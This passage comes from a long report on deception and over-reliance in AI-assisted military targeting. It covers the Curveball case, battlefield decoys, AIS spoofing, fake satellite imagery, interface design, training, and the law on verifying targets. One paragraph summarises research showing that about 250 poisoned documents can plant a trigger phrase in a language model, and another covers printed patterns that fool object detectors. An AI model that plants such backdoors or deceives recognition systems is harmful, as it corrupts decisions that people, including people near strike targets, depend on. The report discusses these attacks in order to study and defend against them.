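John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, later explained why the reporting had looked sound to senior officials. He cited the hundred or so reports, an independent laboratory's finding that the designs were workable, and a 2001 conference at which intelligence officers from four countries had judged the reporting credible. None of this was independent evidence that the factories existed. A workable design showed that the engineer understood the machinery, which he could have done even if he was lying. McLaughlin also cited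 documents that the UN had found, but they suggested only that Iraq had considered mobile production.

Satellite imagery, which Curveball could not influence, contradicted him by showing a wall across the path that he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. They knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and their fear of Iraqi deception kept them from recognising Curveball's lie.

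Warnings about Curveball also failed to reach the people who needed them. In autumn 2002, the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the claim. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, another officer described phoning the CIA's director to warn him the night before the American secretary of state presented the case to the UN. The director told the commission that he did not recall such warnings.

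Curveball does not seem to have been an enemy agent. The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* quotes the commission's finding that the CIA had uncovered no evidence of any organization directing him. The case therefore shows how far one liar's story can spread through a system that combines sources, but not how well a hostile intelligence service could do the same deliberately.

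### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Serbian forces put out dummy weapons during NATO's bombing campaign in Kosovo in 1999. It is still unclear how well they worked, partly because there is no agreed count of what NATO hit. American officials first counted 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, and NATO's later review counted 93, while a Serbian general admitted to losing 13 tanks. *Disjointed War*, a study from the research organization RAND, concludes that the damage was modest. If assessors found no wreck, the Serbs might have towed it away, the bomb might have missed, or the target might have been a dummy.

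NATO's reviewers identified only 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose author had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. The true share could be higher, because a good decoy might fool the reviewers as well as the pilot, and because the figure leaves out the many claimed hits reviewers could not confirm.

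Bombing a decoy can also be a sensible choice. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes flying 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. Pilots at medium altitude could rarely tell a decoy from a real tank, so they often hit both. He argues that when targets are rare and bombs are plentiful, this is better than letting real tanks escape. The threshold rule supports his argument when the decoy stands in an empty field, because a mistake then wastes only one bomb, but not when people are nearby or bombs are running out.

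Hiding probably helped the Serbs more than decoys did. Haun saw their troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO pilots were not allowed to attack, and drive them from village to village to carry out ethnic cleansing. This also put civilians at greater risk, because a pilot who knows that soldiers travel in ordinary cars has reason to doubt that any car is harmless.

Haun himself mistakenly bombed a barn in May 1999, although no decoy was involved. He had reports of Serbian tanks in the village, and saw freshly dug earth banks there with tracks leading to the barn. These signs were genuine, but the tanks had left the day before and the farmers had moved 60 sheep inside. The farmers survived because they were in the house next door. Haun believed he had destroyed Serbian armour until he visited the farm more than a decade later. An enemy who wanted NATO to bomb that barn could have produced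 the same evidence just by driving the tanks out at night.

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and sent their locations to ships armed with cruise missiles, according to a Washington Post story republished in the Press Herald. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ‘lures’ Russian missiles with wooden decoys resembling HIMARS* (2022) reports that the decoys drew at least ten missiles in the first few weeks. That widely repeated figure comes from one unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to the Post.

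The decoys may also have distorted Russia's assessment of its own strikes. Promote Ukraine's *Ukrainian military misleads Russian army* repeats an American diplomat's remark that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Ordinary boasting could also explain the claim. But a commander who believed it would think the launchers were nearly gone, and might trust the drones more because they seemed to be succeeding.

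### False ship positions

Large ships broadcast their position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In June 2021, an AIS tracking site showed the British warship HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 km away. Defender did sail close to Crimea a few days later, and RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats the two events as separate. An analyst who had kept the false track on file could have mistaken the real voyage for the ship's second approach in a week.

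False positions became common around the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that interference near the United Arab Emirates made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait when they were not. A ship's AIS takes its position from satellite navigation, so false navigation signals affect both the ship's own navigation and the position it broadcasts. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explains that an experienced crew will notice when their equipment puts them on land, and can use radar or look at the shore. Other ships receive the false position without that clue. Several shore stations may also report the same position, but only because they all received it from the same transmitter.

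In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after the position on its displays jumped hundreds of miles south, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Salvage took more than five weeks.

Russian tankers now seem to use false positions to avoid attack. LB.ua's *Російські танкери "тіньового флоту" підробляють координати щоб уникнути атак України* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found at least 12 sanctioned tankers broadcasting false positions in the Black Sea. Six of them broadcast two positions at once. Shipping experts think the aim was probably to evade Ukrainian drones, but there is no public measure of whether it worked. Ukraine said in late September that it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, so it was evidently still finding many ships.

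### Fabricated satellite images

During the Iran war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the site was an American naval base in Bahrain and that AI had generated the second image. The post had more than 950,000 views.

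But Iran had attacked that base, and genuine images showed damage. An analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes said in The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) that an AI mock-up of damage in Bahrain had turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". An analyst who exposes a fake should go back to whatever the other evidence supports, rather than treat the fake as proof that the event never happened.

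Other fabrications made American targeting look foolish. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes a fake satellite image that appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft. The National describes a fake video of an inflatable tank, which people shared with jokes about expensive missiles hitting balloons. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* cites reports that the strikes had destroyed real aircraft and parts of air-defence systems.

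If commanders believed such stories, they might come to distrust accurate intelligence. There is no public evidence that any did, and the fakes reached mainly social media users. Armed forces can also check images against those from their own satellites. Outsiders have more trouble checking, because many commercial companies restricted their images during the war. People can also come to doubt genuine pictures. PolitiFact (2026) describes an X account that claimed an authentic photograph published by the New York Times, showing a crowd in Tehran, was AI-generated.

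### Attacks on the software itself

All these deceptions would work on a human analyst. Researchers have also misled recognition software with tricks that a person would probably see through. In 2022 Du, Chen and colleagues placed printed patterns on or near cars and filmed them from above, and a detection program became much worse at finding the cars. The researchers had chosen the program and could design the patterns against it, but an enemy would usually have to guess which program an army uses. Bad weather or a greater distance could also spoil the effect.

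A RAND team led by Li Ang Zhang concluded the same year that using such attacks to hide objects posed less risk to American forces than academic work implied. The attacks require a lot of knowledge about the system, and ordinary concealment is often cheaper. The team also thought that combining different kinds of sensor would make the attacks less effective, which is a point in favour of fusion.

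Data poisoning means corrupting the examples used to train a program. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues found that adding about 250 poisoned documents to a language model's training text was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. This held for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need only a small number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data as many people had assumed.

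This result is far from showing that such a fault could cause a wrongful strike. The models were small by current standards, and an officer would notice gibberish at once, but not a wrong label on a building. The result still matters for trust, because a model with this fault behaves normally until the phrase appears, so a long record of correct answers would not reveal the fault.

### Whether an enemy has caused a wrongful strike this way

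No publicly documented case shows an enemy causing a wrongful strike by deceiving an AI system that fuses intelligence. The danger is inferred from laboratory results and from older deceptions, most of which misled people directly. The inference is reasonable because false information in a document an enemy planted could follow the same route as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Without records of which strikes used AI, the US military might not recognize such a case in its own files. A deceived army also has reason to keep quiet, as does an enemy that hopes to use the same trick again.

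Automation bias probably makes deception easier, but deception can work without it. American analysts believed the informant Curveball without a machine advising them to. Holbrook's volunteers often followed a robot's random advice, which suggests that people would also follow software that an enemy had fed false data. None of the experiments on targeting advice has tested this with an opponent who chooses when the advice is wrong.

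Even well-calibrated trust can fail because the enemy chooses which sites to stage. Suppose a system has correctly identified 95 of every 100 sites, and an officer trusts it exactly that much. If the enemy stages one site, the system may be almost certain to get that one wrong, while its average accuracy hardly changes. The officer's trust then matches the system's overall record but is too high for the staged site.

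### Detecting deception and what it costs

Tracing a report to its origin can be quick. In 2002 American agencies held reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The reports rested on forged documents, one of which referred to a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, although that date was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau voiced serious doubts about the documents in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognized them as forgeries as soon as it received copies.

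Tracing a human source is slower and may be impossible. In December 2002 the CIA again asked to question Curveball, and the foreign service again refused. A commander who ignored every source that could not be questioned would avoid some fabrications but would also lose true reports from allies who protect their informants. Staff also have to trace reports to everyone who has used them, or a discredited claim can return, as happened with one of the sources who supported Curveball.

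Checking against a source the enemy can't reach is more useful than collecting more intelligence of the same kind. The table continues the warehouse example, with its 5 percent chance of staging. Every source is right 80 percent of the time when nobody is deceiving it.

| Evidence | Probability of "military" |
|---|---|
| Three sources the enemy can stage all report "military" | 90% |
| A fourth source of the same kind agrees | 89% |
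| Ten sources of the same kind all agree | 68% |
| Three such sources agree, and one the enemy can't reach also reports "military" | 97% |
| Three such sources agree, but one the enemy can't reach reports "civilian" | 69% |

The Odessa webcam was a check of this kind, because whoever faked the ships' radio positions did not control the camera. In war such checks take time, and Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike in Kosovo. A check that takes a day would therefore lose most moving targets. Requiring a second source can also mean rejecting true reports. When NATO required one to confirm its pilots' claimed hits, it discarded between a third and a half of the claims, some of which were probably true. Commanders who required a second source before attacking would presumably have let many genuine targets go.

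Unusually neat agreement is a warning sign that software can easily look for across thousands of reports. The Russian tankers' false positions repeated identical coordinates, and all carried the time 08:13. DW exposed a fake image of burning oil tanks in Qatar partly because all its explosions were at nearly the same stage. But agreement is suspicious only among sources that normally make mistakes. If each of the ten sources in the table were right 99 percent of the time, they would usually all agree, and the probability would be 95 percent. A rule that rejected every unanimous result would then discard some of the best evidence.

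Suspicion can also cause errors, as it did with the wall in Curveball's story. An analyst who expected Iran to disguise its bases could have explained away the wall and playground at the Minab school as camouflage, though nobody is known to have dismissed the wall that way. More photographs of the site would not have changed that analyst's mind, but enrolment records or a call to a local informant might have.

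## Interface design and training that improve reliance

Useful design and training make officers follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Telling officers to be more suspicious of software would not improve their judgement if they became equally suspicious of everything on the screen. Suppose a system disagrees with an officer 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases. If the officer accepts the system's answer 70 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, 62 of the final decisions are correct. If a lecture on automation bias cuts that rate to 50 percent in both cases, only 50 are correct. A better display might lead the officer to accept 75 percent of the system's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, resulting in 72 correct decisions. A command that mainly fears wrongful strikes might still prefer the more suspicious officer, but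 it could get the same caution by raising its threshold for striking.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Canadian defence researchers studied an identification aid that soldiers might carry on their rifles. It sends a laser query to a figure in the sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. With equal numbers of friends and enemies and no civilians, a figure that doesn't reply is an enemy 80 percent of the time if a quarter of the friendly transponders fail, and 67 percent if half of them do. A soldier should be more willing to shoot when the failure rate is lower.

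Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated an aid with reliability levels of 67 and 80 percent. They told one group of participants the figure and left another group to work it out. To measure reliance they used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell friends from enemies (sensitivity) from their general readiness to shoot (response bias). Sensitivity is

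d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of enemies the person shoots, F is the share of friends, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who shoots 95 percent of enemies and 20 percent of friends has a d′ of about 2.5. So does someone who shoots 85 percent of enemies and 7 percent of friends, which means that the second person is more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The experimenters could calculate the best response bias for each level of reliability, so they could tell whether a participant relied on the aid too much or too little.

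Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarizes the results for Canada's defence research agency. Participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was, but those who knew the true figure trusted it and relied on it appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely linked. In a second experiment, the researchers changed how users activated the aid and what form its signal took, which affected trust but generally not reliance. A survey of users' trust would therefore have detected a difference that hardly affected whom they shot.

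Disclosing a system's reliability requires someone to know the true figure and be willing to share it. Greg Jamieson told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that people do not want to tell researchers how reliable these technologies are because the information is sensitive. A single figure may also be a poor guide to a particular case. An officer who knew only Maven's average test accuracy would trust it too much in terrain where it does much worse.

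### Showing doubt, age and origin

A third Canadian experiment tested ways of showing the reliability figure on the display. When a graphic faded and broke up as reliability fell, participants became better at telling friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. A map could do something similar by drawing a building faintly when its label is uncertain, so that anyone reading the label would also see the uncertainty.

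Such an aid need not slow people down much. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis that tested twelve soldiers, found no practical increase in reaction time when the rifle carried an identification system. However, reading a light is much quicker than reading a target folder, so the result may not apply in a headquarters.

Warning people that information is old may not help them use it. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) gave volunteers a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In the first experiment, people shot more enemies and fewer friends with the map than they did unaided. In the second, 24 laboratory staff, students and other volunteers completed four blocks of trials. The map was up to date in the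 first and last blocks but 10 seconds behind in the middle two. The experimenters told participants about the delay only before the third block.

Participants shot more than 90 percent of enemies in every block. They shot significantly more friends when the map was delayed, and warning them about the delay made no significant difference. The delay mainly made them more willing to shoot, perhaps because they took the lack of a blue dot as evidence of an enemy. This is limited evidence against warnings, because the warned block always came after the unwarned one. By then participants may have already noticed the delay or got used to shooting when they saw no dot. The instructions also described an enemy plan to attack an orphanage, which the experimenters included because earlier volunteers had been too reluctant to shoot.

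Even a participant who took the warning seriously had to work out what it meant. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so each dot should have been a circle with a 15-metre radius, which software could draw. For a seven-year-old building record, software could show the chance that the building's use has since changed, which is easier to act on than "last updated 2019".

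Listing each report's origin may not be enough to prevent double counting either. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found that people who read several agreeing articles were as confident when all the articles drew on one original source as when each had its own. This was true even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. An officer who sees that three reports about the warehouse came from one informant may therefore still feel that there are three reasons to strike. It would be safer for the software to show one line reading "one informant, reported three times" and to count the story once in its score, which requires a record of where each report came from.

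### Explanations and judging first

In tests on ordinary tasks, explanations have often made people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this effect when people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The same tendency could explain why extra detail closed the gap in Israeli officers' willingness to approve strikes.

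Explanations can help when they make a wrong answer quicker to detect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes in which they could check an AI system's answer by tracing the route. On hard mazes, explanations that made checking easier reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. For the school at Minab, the sentence "database lists an IRGC facility inside a naval compound" would have accurately explained why the site was on the list, but it would have made the mistake more convincing. Side-by-side photographs from 2013 and 2018 would have let a reviewer see the new wall and playground within seconds.

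Kahn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of automation bias. They report that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Having people record a judgement before they see the machine's can encourage independent thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Busy officers might well find ways to bypass a design they dislike.

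Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found a less encouraging result in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. This was not an improvement if the goal is to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. However, the extra step did not lengthen the task, so it may be practical to combine it with something that helps people decide which answer is right.

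The targeting experiments can't show whether judging before receiving advice reduces deference, because Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets all answered first. The volunteers still deferred to the robot in more than half of their disagreements with it, so judging first does not prevent deference when people lack confidence in their own answer.

Judging first should help more when the reviewer sees the original evidence without the system's label. An analyst who received only recent images of the Minab building might have described a walled compound with a painted playground before learning that the database listed it as military. Describing 1,000 targets this way, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours. The analyst would also need neutral instructions. In an experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists reported more hostile figures after a briefing that warned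 of a general threat, and some evidence suggested that they also mistook more friends and neutrals for enemies.

### Systems that decline to answer

The rifle aid effectively gives no answer when it receives no reply, and the Canadian research suggests that people find this silence hard to interpret. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado took a missing identification signal as evidence of a missile. A system that leaves a doubtful building blank could cause a similar mistake if one officer reads the blank as "no threat" and another reads it as "no civilians".

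More informative software would show why it has no answer. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a way to do this when identifying distant targets. It builds on Smets's version of Dempster-Shafer theory, which leaves conflict visible. The method accounts for weak evidence, doubt about which object a report refers to, disagreement between sources, and the possibility that the true answer is not on the program's list. Each calls for a different response. For example, an officer might send a drone if the evidence is weak but ask two analysts to compare notes if their reports disagree.

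Letting a program decline unclear cases reduces errors only if the analysts who take them over are more accurate than the program. Suppose a program is right in 95 percent of 800 clear cases and 60 percent of 200 unclear ones. An officer who follows it every time makes 120 mistakes. If the program declines the unclear cases and analysts get 75 percent of them right, the total falls to 90. If the analysts are rushed and get only 55 percent right, it rises to 130.

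Medical research offers evidence that this division of work can reduce errors. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*, built a system that decides whether to use an AI's reading or refer the case to a doctor. On past British breast-screening cases, it would have produced 25 percent fewer false alarms than the usual two-reader procedure without missing more cancers. But the doctors had read those images before the system existed, so the result does not show how they would behave if they knew the system had referred a case to them.

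### Training and the loss of skill

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI which says that training should teach personnel a system's capabilities and limits in order to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results are consistent with training having this effect, since West Point teaches all of them to work with AI, but they don't prove that the teaching was responsible. Only 33 of the 236 cadets answered both questions about AI correctly. West Point could test the effect of training by randomly assigning half of a class to take an AI course first, then comparing the two halves before the others take it.

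Letting people experience failures has better evidence behind it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though they could still accept a false one. A lecture might not change behavior in this way.

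An exercise for targeting staff could include stale records, copied reports and buildings with misleading activity, along with sound targets so that officers also practise accepting good advice. If half of the proposals are wrong, officers may learn to distrust a system that is right 95 percent of the time in use. If the exercise matches the real error rate, 100 proposals will contain only about five errors, so staff would need repeated sessions to see enough of them. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Targeting staff could plant false targets in rehearsals, but doing so in a live strike list would be far too dangerous.

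Experience with failures won't help officers who can no longer do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall.

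Airline pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a simulator. Their control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but they often had trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The comparable risk is that an analyst can still measure a building's coordinates but is out of practice at working out what the building is for.

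A command could preserve that skill by assigning a random 5 percent of its targets to analysts who don't see the software's answer. If each review took an hour, this would take 50 hours for every 1,000 targets. Investigating the cases where the analysts and the software disagreed would also help the command estimate how often the software is wrong. But they would probably agree when both relied on the same false record.

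### The checks added to Maven

The tools that Palantir added after the Minab strike look for inconsistencies and gaps in the original intelligence that human reviewers missed, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Such a tool could compare a building's label with recent imagery and flag anything that might disqualify the target, such as a playground. That would have directly addressed the error at Minab if the tool had access to the evidence. A check limited to the targeting database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note.

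Some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven already flagged stale intelligence. Now that it has such a function, they have better reason to expect a warning and may look even less carefully when none appears. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers working alone would catch half of those errors. The table assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching the errors the new check misses and the errors it flags.

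| What happens | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| Reviewers work without the check | 15 |
| The check catches 70% and reviewers stay as careful | 4.5 |
| The check catches 70% and reviewers stop looking | 9 |
| The check catches 30% and reviewers stop looking | 21 |

A good check is worth having even if everyone comes to depend on it, but a poor one can leave the command worse off than before. The danger is greatest for errors the tool was not designed to find. If it looks only for outdated records, a reviewer who relaxes because nothing was flagged may miss that the software has mistaken a bakery for a rocket store. When the tool flags nothing, the screen should therefore state what it checked and what it did not, for example "compared with imagery from last week; use of the building not confirmed".

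TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir was emphasizing civilian protection by November 2026. This gives the company a commercial reason to present such checks favourably. In an October interview with CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argued that AI companies are responsible for defective products, while a business that misuses a licensed AI product that works as expected is responsible for the result. This distinction is hard to apply when a warning function works as specified but users commonly believe it covers more than it does. Palantir and Central Command could find out whether officers misunderstand its coverage by asking them what a clear screen means, then giving them a rehearsal list with known errors, some of which the tool cannot detect. They would need to run the exercise with and without the tool and count both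 the wrong targets approved and the valid ones rejected.

The table compares the remedies. Few of the tests used military staff, and none of the results measure wrongful strikes in war.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the aid's reliability | Wang and colleagues' rifle aid | Reliance closer to the best level overall | Included in the same measure | Little for users, but someone must test the aid |
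| Show reliability within the answer | Third Canadian rifle experiment | Fading graphic helped people tell friends from enemies | Included in the same measure | Probably small |
| Warn that data are old | Bryant and Smith | No significant fall in friends shot | Enemies shot stayed above 90% | Very small |
| List the origin of reports | Yousif and colleagues' articles | People still counted copies as support | Not tested | Small if software traces the origins |
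| Explain the answer | Bansal and colleagues; Vasconcelos and colleagues | More accepted in the first study, fewer in the second when checking became easy | More accepted in the first study | Reading time, but may shorten checks |
| Judge first | Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists | Less accepted | Less accepted | No increase in that test |
| Decline doubtful cases | Dvijotham and colleagues' past screening cases | 25% fewer false alarms | No more cancers missed | Staff must handle the declined cases |
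| Teach about AI | Kahn and colleagues' cadets | Less accepted, but cause unproven | No clear difference | Course time |
| Practise with failures | Bahner and colleagues' simulator | More checking, but some risk remained | Not established | Training, then longer checks |
| Re-check intelligence in Maven | Press reports that the tools exist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

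## Legal duties and command procedures before a strike

A warning that a record is old protects people only if someone must act on it and can still stop the strike. The law of war imposes such duties on attackers, and commands try to meet them through a series of checks. The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions.

### The duty to verify and the benefit of the doubt

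Article 57 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building doesn't qualify just because it used to be a barracks.

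Under Article 50, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is in military use, they must presume that it isn't.

Both rules take effect only when somebody has a doubt. The Minab entry listed a naval facility, so a reviewer who read nothing else had no doubt to resolve and did not know that the building was a school. The presumption is most useful when reviewers can see that sources conflict or that the evidence is thin, but fused output can hide both problems from them.

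The United States has not ratified the treaty, though 177 states have, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts. But the United States is still bound by customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts the duties to verify and to cancel as customary, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts Article 57 and the definition of a military objective as customary. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether the rules on doubt are customary.

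The Pentagon used to deny in its Law of War Manual that any presumption of civilian status existed in cases of doubt. It argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

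Nasu and Watts object that the manual's new presumption is broader than the treaty's, because it applies from the outset and not only in cases of doubt. They note that Britain applies the treaty's rule only to "substantial doubt", and that Norway weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack, much as the threshold rule does. The practical change may be small, since the earlier manual had all but stated the presumption already, according to one argument reported in Lawfare. The old and new versions probably lead to the same result when a database record is false, because the "information available" includes that record, and an entry reading "naval facility" is enough to rebut the presumption unless someone looks further. The duty to verify therefore matters more than the presumption.

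### What "feasible" means when a check takes seconds

Governments generally interpret "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account. Just Security argues that this standard requires at least reasonably current data, and that relying on years-old intelligence about a fixed site is hard to defend when commercial satellite images showed its new use.

Software arguably makes the duty to take precautions stricter. A program can list in seconds every target whose evidence predates a chosen day, so a command can no longer plead that it had no time to check. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo says that systems like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt users to bring in newer imagery, and that failing to set this up correctly would itself breach the duty.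 It is doubtful that Maven could do this at the time of the Minab strike, because officials later said that staff had wrongly expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir has reportedly added such checks since then, so Bo's argument is stronger for later strikes.

The opposing argument is that the query is quick but checking the records it flags takes too long. If it flags 300 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needs 30 minutes to check each, the work takes 150 hours, or a day and a half for ten analysts working ten-hour days. Most of the flagged records will be correct, and a mobile launcher may have left before the checks are done. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 manual, it stressed that the law lets commanders decide "at the speed of relevance" based on good-faith assessments.

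This objection is persuasive for moving targets but weak for fixed ones. A command that has kept a site on its list for years, and chooses the day of the attack, can usually spare a day and a half. If not, it can postpone striking the flagged sites. Some targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026. An enemy could falsely label a barracks as a school on such a map, but the label would only prompt a person to check the site again and wouldn't rule out a strike.

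### What each check can catch

American forces carry out these duties through the procedures below. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026 without publishing either version, so current details may differ from the 2018 text.

| Check | Error it can catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validation with an expiry date | A record that nobody has reviewed for too long | The reviewer rereads the old entry and renews the date |
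| No-strike list | An attack on a site already recorded as protected | The site's new use never reached the list |
| Positive identification | The wrong person, vehicle or building | The observer confirms only that the site matches the file |
| Collateral damage estimate | Excessive harm to people near a real target | The target itself is civilian |
| Legal review | An unlawful attack on the facts as stated | The stated facts are false |
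| Second reviewer with separate evidence | A false label or a wrong inference | The "separate" evidence has the same origin |
| Authority to abort | An error that becomes visible after approval | Nobody is watching, or the weapon has already hit |

Most of these checks can rely on the same database, and when they do, adding more of them gives little protection against a false entry. Suppose a list contains 30 errors, of which 20 are false records and 10 are mistakes that a careful reader could spot in the folder. If four checks each catch half of the remaining visible mistakes, fewer than one will be left on average, but all 20 false records will pass with four reviews on file.

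American doctrine tries to prevent this. Just Security interprets it as requiring targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a site's existing database code. An expiry date helps only if renewal requires new evidence of what the building is used for. A no-strike list can also fail if its information is outdated. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map, and a list compiled from that map would have protected the wrong address.

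Positive identification means reaching reasonable certainty, usually by observation, that the object in view is a lawful target. It works well for a tank, which can be recognized by its appearance. For a building, an observer can match the roof to the photograph in the target folder without learning who is inside. Watching the entrance for a morning supplies evidence that the database doesn't have.

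Lawyers are supposed to examine targets at each level of command, but Just Security concludes that legal review based on stale data would not have exposed the error at Minab. A lawyer can still ask when someone last confirmed a building's use and refuse to advise until there is an answer, but that takes independence. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and removed other senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) ("JAGs" are military lawyers) reports that he ordered an overhaul of the military's legal offices days after the Minab strike. There is no public evidence that either step changed the advice on any particular target.

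Aborting a strike is the last chance to prevent harm, but someone has to see a reason to abort. In Kabul, a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school at Minab in succession, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. It is not publicly known whether officers saw the result of the first missile before the others arrived, or whether they had programmed all three in advance. If they had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, the duty to cancel had little practical effect.

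### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

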